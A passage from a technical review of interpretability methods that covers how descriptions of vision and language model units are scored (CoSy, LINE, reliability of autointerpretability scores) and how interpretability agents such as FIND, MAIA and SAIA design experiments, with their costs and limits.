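Measuring recall requires judgements only for images that activate the unit, perhaps a few dozen, while IoU and correlation require a concept value for every image in the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric passing both tests.

A common compromise is to score the description on a sample of half top-activating inputs and half random ones. The autointerpretability score that Chiaburu and colleagues adapted for SAE features uses five images of each kind. This sampling makes even correlation less reliable. With 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test.

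For example, suppose a unit activates on 200 of 100,000 images, and a description fits those 200 plus 200 others. The unit's top 25 images all fit the description. About 5% of random samples of 25 images contain one of the 200 wrong ones. In the other 95%, the broad description gets the same score as the correct one. Giving each random image a larger weight, to make up for how rarely it is sampled, corrects the bias, though the score may still be noisy if there are few random images.

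A model can also fill in the whole concept vector. In their earlier work on linear explanations, Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well a phrase fits each image. Correlating those estimates with the activations gives a score that covers the whole dataset without human labels, though SigLIP's mistakes affect it.

### Testing a description on generated images

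Kopf and colleagues took a different route in 2024 with CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, which has become a standard benchmark for descriptions of vision units. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who used it to evaluate their method LINE, describe three steps:

1. A text-to-image model generates a set of pictures from the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of natural photographs, such as the ImageNet validation set.
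3. Software compares the unit's activations on the two sets, using AUC and MAD.

CoSy's version of MAD divides the difference by the standard deviation of the control activations:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\mu(A_t) - \mu(A_{control})}{\sigma(A_{control})}$$

Here $A_t$ are the unit's activations on pictures generated from the description $t$, $\mu$ is the average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A MAD of 3 means the generated pictures activate the unit three standard deviations more than an average photograph.

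Both metrics fail the missing-labels test, so CoSy can favour descriptions that are too narrow. For example, the red unit from earlier sections responds about twice as strongly to fire engines as to other red things. If the generated images match the descriptions, "fire engine" gets a MAD of about 12.8 and "red object" about 6.7, while AUC is at least 0.99 for both. Correlation over the whole dataset reverses the order, at 0.95 for "red object" and 0.41 for "fire engine".

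Real units show signs of the same problem. For the DINOv3 neuron that responds to hares and rabbits, Zaigrajew and colleagues report a CoSy AUC of 0.99 for "hare" and 0.97 for the broader "leporid". For one neuron in a ResNet-50, three methods proposed "street sign", "aircraft" and "lamps", which scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94. The neuron may respond to all three, but then each phrase gets a near-perfect score despite omitting the other two.

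### The case for CoSy

CoSy's metrics suit its images better than the sanity tests suggest. The control photographs aren't labeled for arbitrary phrases, so CoSy has to treat all of them as not showing the concept, although some do. A metric that is sensitive to missing labels would therefore score correct descriptions too low.

Suppose the unit responds to all pets and the description is "pet". The generator produces 50 images of pets, and 100 of the 1,000 control photographs also happen to show pets. The unit activates on all 150, but only the 50 generated images count as pets, so a perfect description gets an IoU of 0.33. Its AUC is 0.95, much closer to the 1 it should score. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this argument and call the insensitivity desirable for generated images, but they advise against relying on AUC or MAD alone.

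No labelled dataset covers every phrase that a language model might write, such as "bathroom fixture" or "splashes". CoSy can test any phrase that its image generator can draw, on any network, and it treats all description methods the same way.

One fix is to measure precision on generated images, whose prompts specify what they should show, and recall on natural images labeled by people or a model. F1 then combines the two scores, an approach one study of language models already uses. Alternatively, a second model could judge every image, including the controls, so that none lacks a label.

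### How LINE and older methods score

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE against CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on 100 units from each network. They scored the descriptions with CoSy and, because CoSy has known weaknesses, also with the SigLIP correlation. Each cell below gives the CoSy AUC, then the correlation.

| Network and training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
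|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 | 0.64 / 0.008 |
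| DINOv3 | 0.94 / 0.032 | 0.76 / 0.009 | 0.76 / 0.024 | 0.62 / 0.011 |
| Overall | 0.95 / 0.047 | 0.84 / 0.024 | 0.82 / 0.024 | 0.76 / 0.041 |

LINE has the highest AUC for every network. It also has the highest MAD, averaging 3.71 overall, compared with 2.74 for CLIP-Dissect, 2.06 for Describe-and-Dissect and 1.81 for INVERT. All of these differences are statistically significant except the MAD difference between LINE and CLIP-Dissect on the Places365 ResNet-18.

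The correlations are tiny. LINE's overall correlation of 0.047 means that the predictions explain about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activation, and even its best average, 0.081, corresponds to less than 1%. The original paper prints these correlations multiplied by ten, so 0.047 appears as 0.47. Another of its tables has an entry of 1.11, which is above the maximum possible value for an ordinary correlation.

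The descriptions could still be right, because SigLIP's similarity scores are a crude predictor and a polysemantic unit may have no short phrase that predicts it well. But even "fire engine", which covers only a twentieth of the red unit's images, would reach 0.41 under ideal conditions. On this evidence, the units aren't close to being fully explained, although an AUC of 0.95 suggests that they are.

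The two metrics also rank the methods differently. Describe-and-Dissect comes last overall on AUC but a close second on correlation, and it beats LINE on both Places365 networks. Its results on the two transformers are unreliable because Zaigrajew and colleagues found a bug in how its code crops images for them. Without those two networks, its average correlation would be 0.058 and LINE's 0.056.

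### How fair the comparison is

LINE has an advantage on CoSy because it searches for the phrase whose generated pictures activate the unit most, which is very close to what CoSy measures. LINE also normally uses the same image generator as CoSy, but this explains only a small part of its lead. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to FLUX, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41, still above the older methods. The similarity between LINE's objective and CoSy's measure could explain more of the lead, but changing the generator doesn't test that.

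LINE's results with its starting vocabulary are some evidence for this. Without any search, the best concept in that vocabulary gets an AUC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.045. The search halves the remaining gap to a perfect AUC but adds only 0.002 to the correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that tuning the search toward the metrics that pass the sanity tests might yield better descriptions in practice.

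CoSy had added the ImageNet and Places365 class names to the vocabularies of two older methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which improved their results. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed these names for fairness and also limited INVERT to a single concept, the setting its developers recommend. With up to three concepts, INVERT reaches an AUC of 0.88 and a correlation of 0.051, and this correlation is slightly higher than that of single-phrase LINE.

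LINE also improves when it joins its three best concepts with "and". Its CoSy AUC rises only from 0.95 to 0.96, but its correlation rises from 0.047 to 0.072. Zaigrajew and colleagues kept the single phrase as their main result because the combined descriptions can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

### Would the score be the same next time?

Even a sound metric is of limited use if its scores depend on incidental choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) measured this dependence for the autointerpretability scores of SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The study did not include a vision model.

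They compared four ways of scoring a description with a language model:

- In simulation, the model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it says which passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones.
- Purity measures whether the feature's high activations are exclusive to the described concept.

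For about 250 features at a time, they changed one part of the pipeline and checked whether the same features still got the higher scores. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means a feature gets the same score every time, and 0 means the scores show no consistent differences between features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers call anything under 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

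| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

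Rewording a description changed scores little except in fuzzing. Drawing a different random set of examples from the same texts changed them far more, and for simulation and purity it left no reliable differences between features. Under most metrics, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. The descriptions stayed similar even when their scores diverged, so comparing descriptions would not reveal this.

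Some of the instability across text collections may reflect real differences in how features behave, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both collections of general web text.

van der Ben and colleagues also compared three kinds of SAE. The kind of SAE accounted for less than 7% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the random draw accounted for 59%. Its largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%. A difference between two SAEs in one such evaluation could thus easily come from the examples.

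Averages over many features are more stable than individual scores. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four text collections. The ICC can also be low because the features are all about equally easy to describe, so even modest noise would change their ranking. The results therefore cast the most doubt on using scores to pick particular units for closer study, as pipelines often do.

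It is not yet known whether vision scores are equally unstable. Chiaburu and colleagues used a version of simulation with images that tests each description on only ten images, so the score probably depends on which images are drawn. Repeating the evaluation with several random draws would show how much it varies.

### What the unit does to the output

All the metrics in this section measure how well a description predicts when a unit activates. Oikarinen and colleagues call such descriptions input-based. An output-based description is about how the unit affects the network's output.

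The two are different functions. Write the network as $f(x) = g(a(x), r(x))$, where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, $r(x)$ contains the activations of the other units in its layer, and $g$ stands for all later layers. An input-based description approximates $a(x)$. An output-based description has to predict what happens when somebody sets the unit to another value $z$:

$$g(z, r(x)) - g(a(x), r(x))$$

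Suppose two units both activate at 5 on snowy scenes and at 0 elsewhere. The first has a weight of 2 on the "sled" score, so it adds 10 on snowy scenes. The second has a weight of 0.01, so it adds 0.05. The description "snow" gets a perfect score for both units, although only the first has much influence on the answer. Setting each unit to zero and measuring the change in the "sled" score would show this difference.

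Some tests that look causal are still input-based. Zaigrajew and colleagues edited a steam train out of a photograph and measured the drop in a unit's activation. The drop is evidence that the train caused the activation, but it leaves open whether the network's answer depended on the unit. Hernandez and colleagues did test the output, by deleting text units and measuring the classifier's accuracy.

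Oikarinen and colleagues limited their framework to input-based descriptions, which cover what activates a unit, because these are more common and apply even to directions with no direct effect on the output. They consider this perhaps the framework's most significant limitation and think an ideal account would cover both input and output, possibly with a separate description for each. For example, a unit that responds to snow and raises the scores for sleds, skis and snowmobiles might need "snow" for its input and "winter transport" for its output.

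## Agents that design their own experiments

LINE repeats the same kind of experiment in every round of its search for a description. An interpretability agent, by contrast, is a language model that chooses an experiment to run on another model, writes the code for it and reads the result before choosing the next one. For example, it could change a fire engine in an image from red to blue to check whether a unit responds to the vehicle or to its colour.

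### Practice on functions with known answers

The first such agents worked with text and numbers. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND*, a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions whose behaviour they set themselves. The agent must describe each function using only the inputs it chooses and the outputs it observes.

There are 1,000 numeric functions, 1,000 that manipulate strings of letters, and a smaller group that imitates parts of a language model. In that last group, some functions look up a fact, such as a country's capital, and may have a deliberate exception, such as returning nothing for countries in Asia. Others respond to a hidden concept. They take a word and return

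$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that a language model, Vicuna-13B, assigns to the answers "associated with the concept" and "not associated". Words that people had listed for a concept scored 0.85 on average and words from other concepts 0.08, so the functions mostly behave as intended.

In one published run, the agent was GPT-4 and the hidden concept was "road transport":

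1. GPT-4 tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" scored high, at 0.98.
2. It tried four emotions, "bicycle" and "airplane". "Bicycle" scored 0.41 and the rest almost zero.
3. It tried more kinds of transport. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero.
4. It tried "motorcycle" (0.95), "scooter" (0.54) and several craft that fly or dive, which all scored close to zero.
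5. It concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

This is nearly right. But a train is also ground transport, and GPT-4 did not follow up on its low score.

GPT-4 made a worse mistake in a run with a numeric function that drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x = 5.7$. It sensibly tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the output included 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6. But it misread these results and reported that the drop lies between −6 and 0.

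Schwettmann and colleagues scored descriptions of concepts and facts by giving each one to another language model along with three examples, only one of which came from the function. The score is how often that model picks the right example, so random guessing scores about 0.33. They compared agents with a simpler method in which the language model describes ten fixed examples, two of them relevant, without running any experiments.

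| Model | Method | Concepts | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Experiments only | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Fixed examples only | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | Both | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | Experiments only | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | Fixed examples only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Good examples mattered more than experiments for identifying hidden concepts. Agents tend to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Once GPT-4 had the examples, its own experiments did not raise its score. Experiments helped much more with facts, where an agent has to look for exceptions.

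The best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. Functions that combine two operations were usually harder to describe, and agents often missed small exceptions. Some weaker models didn't really experiment. Llama-2, for example, often made up a function's output instead of running the function.

### MAIA's tools

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, extended the approach to vision models. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It writes short Python programs that can call on these tools:

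- A function runs images through the network, returns the unit's highest activation on each one and highlights where it occurred.
- A search returns the 15 top-activating images from ImageNet's validation set.
- Stable Diffusion generates images from prompts.
- InstructPix2Pix edits an image according to a written instruction.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V describes an image or summarises what several images have in common. It doesn't know the current hypotheses, so they can't influence its answer.
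- A log stores results for later experiments.

When MAIA studies a unit, such as one that seems to respond to bowties, it often starts with the photographs that activate the unit most, though it doesn't have to. GPT-4V then lists possible explanations and writes prompts to test them. In one published run, MAIA generated images of a bowtie on a pet and a bowtie on a child to test whether the wearer matters. An edit can then replace the bowtie with a plain shirt while keeping the rest of the image unchanged. GPT-4V compares the activations and either plans another experiment or finishes with a description and a short label.

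This flexibility is useful for studying the red unit from earlier sections, whose top photographs all show fire engines. An agent could repaint one of the engines blue and generate a red sofa. If the tools work, the activation should fall to about 0 for the blue engine and reach about 4 for the sofa. Those two images would rule out "fire engine", but the agent has to decide to make them.

### Results on 300 real units

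Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units in each of three models: the classifier ResNet-152, a DINO vision transformer and a convolutional version of CLIP. They also asked eight interpretability researchers to describe a quarter of the units using MAIA's tools. The researchers used a median of seven rounds of experiments per unit, and up to 39 for the difficult ones.

To compare descriptions from MILAN, MAIA and the researchers, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should fit each description and seven that should be unrelated to it, giving 42 prompts per unit. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least. If a description is good, the unit should activate strongly on images from the first group and weakly on images from the second. Like CoSy's metrics, this test can reward descriptions that are too narrow.

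Each cell below gives the average activation for fitting images, then for unrelated ones.

| Layer | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, block 2 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| ResNet-152, block 3 | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 3.50 / −1.15 | 6.31 / −0.81 | 8.64 / −1.06 |
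| CLIP, block 1 | 1.92 / 2.16 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| CLIP, block 4 | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes mostly from the later layers. In the early layers, none of the descriptions predicted much, including the researchers' own. This fits the earlier evidence that textures and edges are hard to put into words, though image generators may also be bad at drawing them.

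Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA's descriptions are often on par with the experts', which is true for CLIP. In the third block of ResNet-152, however, MAIA did no better than MILAN, and images that fit the experts' descriptions activated the units twice as strongly as images that fit MAIA's. The experts' figure comes from only about six units, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

### Synthetic neurons

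Nobody knows the correct description of a real hidden unit, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons with planted answers. Each one uses Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a phrase, and a second model, SAM, that outlines them. The detector's confidence serves as the activation. There are three types:

- Some respond to one concept, such as stripes.
- Some respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains, like a polysemantic neuron.
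- Some respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

Online workers saw the known correct answer along with two competing descriptions and chose the description that matched it better. They chose MAIA's description over MILAN's in 73% of trials and over the researchers' in 53%. They chose the researchers' description over MILAN's in 83%.

The 53% is best read as a tie. The researchers described only about 21 of the neurons. With ten judges per comparison, that gives roughly 210 judgements and a 95% interval at least as wide as 46% to 60%. The paper reports an interval of ±0.1 percentage points, which looks far too narrow.

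MAIA's lead over MILAN is more solid, but it doesn't measure how often MAIA was right, since workers had to choose one description even if both were poor. The headline figures also combine all three types of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found both meanings of a polysemantic one.

The synthetic neurons are also easier than real ones because each starts from a phrase that an object detector can recognise, so a good name always exists. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes neurons that detect edges or patterns such as the spokes shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels.

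### Stopping at a striking image

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested which tools matter by limiting MAIA to photographs or to generated images. Neither version matched the full system on average, which agrees with FIND's result that agents do best with both examples and experiments.

The choice of image generator made a large difference for some models. In CLIP, the average activation on fitting images was 2.34 with photographs alone, 3.62 with Stable Diffusion and 4.34 with the newer generator DALL-E 3. In ResNet-152, the three figures were 3.53, 3.56 and 4.64. In DINO, however, DALL-E 3 scored slightly lower than Stable Diffusion (1.88 against 1.98).

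A better image generator would not fix the way MAIA draws conclusions. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it sometimes shows confirmation bias. When a generated image activates a unit more than any of the photographs, MAIA may describe the unit from that image alone. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the unit very strongly, stopped experimenting and returned a much too specific description. A bright picture of a fire engine could lead it to make the same mistake with the red unit.

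Another limitation of MAIA is that it depends on commercial models, which have access costs and rate limits. Rott Shaham and colleagues designed the system so that others could replace its parts with open models. Lopez Camuñas, Li and colleagues presented such a version, *OpenMAIA*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Open models also make it easier to repeat an investigation later, since a company can withdraw a commercial model at any time.

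### An agent that checks its conclusion

MAIA decides for itself when it has enough evidence. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent with similar tools, and adds a compulsory test at the end of each investigation. SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

SAIA also has a narrower task. It takes a model that scores images for the presence of an object and looks for an attribute that raises or lowers the score while the object stays in the picture. For example, a vase detector may give higher scores to vases that contain flowers. SAIA examines the model's output and does not identify the internal units that produce it.

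1. In the hypothesis stage, SAIA views the top-scoring photographs, lists attributes that might matter, and generates or edits images to test them. It continues until it reaches a conclusion.
2. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes 20 prompts, all containing the object. Ten include the attribute and should score high. The other ten leave it out and should score low.
3. An image generator, Flux, draws the pictures, and the vision model scores them.
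4. If the two groups have sufficiently different average scores, SAIA stops and returns its conclusion.
5. Otherwise, it receives the pictures and their scores, writes new hypotheses and returns to the hypothesis stage.

In one run, SAIA concluded that a teddy bear detector favours educational settings. The test pictures didn't support this well, because the highest scores went to pictures of children interacting with the bear. SAIA then used child interaction as a new hypothesis.

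The prompt for the last step presents the old conclusion as the work of a "fellow scientist", which may make that conclusion easier for the language model to criticise. Li and colleagues limit SAIA to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. If no conclusion passes the test, SAIA returns the one with the best result.

### 130 models with planted reliance

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors that rely on 18 kinds of attribute. Some respond more strongly to objects of a certain colour or material, such as red buses or ceramic vases. Others depend on the surroundings, the state of the object, or the age or gender of a person in the picture. The set also includes detectors that reverse stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the person is a man.

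Each detector combines two existing models. Grounding DINO gives the object a score $O(x)$, and another model checks whether the attribute is present. If the object is in the image, the final score is

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach scores only 0.08 in a forest. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it scores 0.4. (Li and colleagues also call $\alpha$ itself the multiplier, but that would conflict with their statement that a larger $\alpha$ means stronger reliance.)

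They first measured how well each conclusion predicts the detector's behaviour. As in SAIA's own check, a language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of pictures whose scores fall on the expected side of a threshold.

This score rose over the rounds for both strong and weak reliance and approached the score of the planted answer. SAIA needed more rounds to find weak reliance. It beat three alternatives: a single MILAN-style description of the top images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, and the best of ten such agents.

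Scores for the reversed stereotypes also rose over the rounds but stayed lower than those for the familiar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's biases limit which hypotheses it generates, which is a worrying weakness in a tool for finding unexpected behaviour.

### When the test is also the goal

SAIA revises its conclusion until generated pictures confirm it, and the predictiveness score uses almost the same test. The score is therefore likely to improve over the rounds, even if some conclusions only describe something that tends to accompany the planted attribute. For example, if generated pictures of classrooms usually contain children, "educational settings" could predict the scores of a detector that actually responds to children.

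The comparison with ten MAIA-style agents partly addresses this concern. Li and colleagues chose the best of the ten by predictiveness score, so the grading measure also favored that agent, but SAIA still beat it. Revising a conclusion after a failed prediction seems to help more than starting again several times.

Comparing the conclusions with the planted answers gives better evidence. GPT-4 read the planted answer and chose which of two conclusions was closer to it in meaning. For strong reliance, it chose SAIA's conclusion in 59% to 62% of trials, depending on the alternative. SAIA's advantage was smaller for weak reliance.

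The judge does not use the generated pictures, so its preference is more independent evidence that reflection brings SAIA closer to the truth. The gain is modest, though. Some of the trials were probably near-ties in which both conclusions were right. If half of the trials were near-ties and split evenly, a 60% preference overall would mean that SAIA won 70% of the rest. The comparison doesn't show how many of the 130 answers SAIA got right.

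### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues built ten more detectors that each rely on two attributes. Five give a full score only when both are present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. The other five require only one of the two, so a wooden bench in an office or a metal bench on a beach also gets a full score.

| Rule | Agent | Both found | One found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required (AND) | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
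| Both required (AND) | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either is enough (OR) | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either is enough (OR) | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA's test is well suited to AND conditions, where a picture scores high only if it contains both of two concepts, such as wooden benches and a beach. Suppose SAIA first concludes "wooden benches". Many of the ten pictures it expects to score high will show wooden benches away from a beach. These will score low, so SAIA can infer that its conclusion is incomplete.

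With OR, the same incomplete conclusion can pass. Wooden benches score high everywhere, while metal benches score low unless the generator happens to put one on a beach. If it doesn't, nothing in the scores prompts SAIA to continue.

Li and colleagues also suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute, but this can't explain the three OR detectors for which it found neither. For the bench detector, SAIA's conclusion was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is related to both attributes but identifies neither.

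This matters because polysemantic units such as neuron 4e:55 also follow an OR rule, so an agent that can describe only one of two alternatives will leave out much of what they do. The results come from only five detectors per rule, but they suggest that an agent should keep investigating after its description passes a test. It could search for high-scoring photographs that don't fit the current description. For the OR bench detector, this would find metal benches on beaches.

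### Findings in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. The agent concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. In YOLOv8, a detector they tested for autonomous driving, it found that pedestrians score higher near crosswalks and cyclists score higher when seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

They checked these conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average score for each group.

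| Concept | Generated: with / without | Real: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the predicted direction in real photographs, but their sizes change a lot. The effects in CLIP shrink, to only 0.01 for wine glasses. The effects in YOLOv8 grow, so the generated pictures understated them.

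The CLIP findings may not be faults. Outside a classroom, little in a photograph distinguishes a teacher from any other adult, so it seems reasonable for CLIP to score such a photograph as less similar to "teacher". Li and colleagues say that SAIA is meant to find such dependencies and that users should judge whether they are harmful.

The pedestrian result is more serious, because a car should detect people wherever they cross. But photographs with and without crosswalks can differ in other ways, such as how far away the people are. Editing the crosswalks out of real street photographs would give a better estimate of how much the crosswalks themselves matter.

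### Newer agents

By late 2026, much stronger models had replaced GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results above probably underestimate what current agents could do. In FIND, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the score on facts from 0.37 to 0.78 when agents had no examples. A current model should also be less likely to misread a list of numbers.

A stronger language model won't solve everything. When given examples to start from, GPT-3.5 scored almost as well as GPT-4 on hidden concepts (0.88 against 0.89), so access to the right inputs can matter more than the model. SAIA's trouble with OR comes at least partly from a test that incomplete answers can pass, though a better language model might look for a second attribute without being told to.

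MAIA itself is still in use. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) uses it to name a small number of SAE features from a vision model. The paper doesn't check whether the names are correct, and it recommends that people review them before relying on them for important decisions.

Some 2026 agents for language models also help find the units to interpret. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) combines two loops. In the first, an agent proposes competing descriptions of a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. In the second, an agent looks for new features by writing sets of prompts, linking prompts that produce similar activations, and picking features that separate one set from another and seem to share a meaning. The paper reports that the agent's descriptions improve on those written in a single pass for Gemma-2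 models.

This system has less freedom than MAIA in one respect. Its coordinating agent is instructed not to invent tasks, so it can only pass work between two specialised agents, one that extracts SAE features and one that explains them. This should make runs easier to repeat, but the search is still limited to the features in the SAE.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a more open-ended agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that studies parts of a language model's circuits. In each round it reviews the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can also change activations inside the model and observe the effect. MAIA's standard tools only change the input image, so MAIA can find out what activates a unit but can't test how the unit affects the output.

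A feature search for vision models could work like the one for language models. An agent would generate two sets of images, such as benches with and without people, and look for SAE features that separate them. Image generators would make this harder, because the two sets may also differ in ways the agent didn't ask for, such as lighting or background.

### What agents cost

Li and colleagues report that ten rounds of SAIA cost about $3, at 10 to 20 minutes per round. A typical run of three rounds would then cost about $0.90 and take 45 minutes. If describing an internal unit takes as much work, the totals are as follows:

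| Units | Number | Cost | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's channels | 5,500 | $5,000 | 172 days |
| One CLIP SAE from Prisma | 49,152 | $44,000 | 4.2 years |

Running many agents in parallel would reduce the time but not the cost. Changes in model prices could considerably alter these estimates, but agents will remain much slower than methods such as CLIP-Dissect, which process each image once and reuse the activations for every unit.

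Investigating only the units that matter for a particular task saves money. *AnyBottle* starts with an SAE of 8,192 features and an ordinary classifier. It builds a smaller classifier from a few SAE features, finds the images on which the two classifiers disagree most, and adds the feature that best explains the disagreement. It repeats this until the smaller classifier is about as accurate as the original or stops improving.

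For a task with ten easily distinguished classes, Stammer and colleagues needed 34 features on average. At SAIA's prices, investigating them all would cost about $31. A harder task, classifying skin lesions, needed 447 features, which would cost about $400 to investigate. The smaller classifier was 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the original on that task.

The drawback is that the selection depends on the task and the images. A feature that responds to something rare or unexpected may not help explain any disagreement, in which case no agent will investigate it. The selected features also may not be the ones the original classifier uses, since the method only requires them to reproduce its outputs.

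### A pipeline with two tiers

Anyone who needs descriptions of all units could describe most of them with a method that takes little compute and use agents only where the description is doubtful. A description could count as doubtful if another method gives a different one, if it predicts the unit's activations badly, or if the unit's moderately activating images look unlike its top ones. The agent would start with the existing descriptions and images, as in the setup that worked best in FIND.

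If 10% of the features in one of Prisma's CLIP SAEs were disputed, agents would have to investigate about 4,900 features, which would cost roughly $4,400. A unit's score can change a lot with the choice of images, and van der Ben and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. When a unit scores poorly, it would therefore be sensible to score it again with different images before sending an agent.

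The bigger risk is that two low-compute methods agree on a wrong description. Both might describe the red unit as a fire-engine detector because they rely on the same top-activating images. Comparing those images with moderately activating ones would catch this error, but other shared errors could remain.

Agents should therefore also investigate a random sample of undisputed units. A sample of 200 would cost about $180. If the agents found 20 wrong descriptions, the error rate among all undisputed units would be about 10%, with a margin of roughly four percentage points. That estimate depends on the agents being right, so a person should check some of the cheap descriptions they accept and some they reject.

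## Tracing how units combine into circuits

A description of one unit leaves out which earlier units activate it and which later units depend on it. Olah and colleagues traced these connections in InceptionV1 by reading the weights. Newer methods automatically estimate the connections and select a circuit, which researchers then test by removing parts of the network.

### What a circuit claim asserts

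Suppose a researcher says that 200 connections form the circuit with which a network recognises zebras. This implies that the 200 connections are enough to recognise zebras, and that the network does worse without them. If the researcher also draws a diagram, it implies that the parts influence each other as the arrows show. The usual tests are:

- Keep only the circuit. Software neutralises everything else and measures how much of the network's performance survives.
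- Remove only the circuit. Software neutralises the circuit, leaves the rest alone and measures how much performance is lost.
- Use a random set of equal size. Any network gets worse when it loses enough parts, so the circuit has to do better than chance on the other two tests.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) expresses the keep-only result as a fraction:

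$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the score for the class, $G$ is the whole network, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything neutralised. If the zebra score is 12 for the whole network, 2 with everything neutralised and 10 with only the circuit, $f(C)$ is 0.8.

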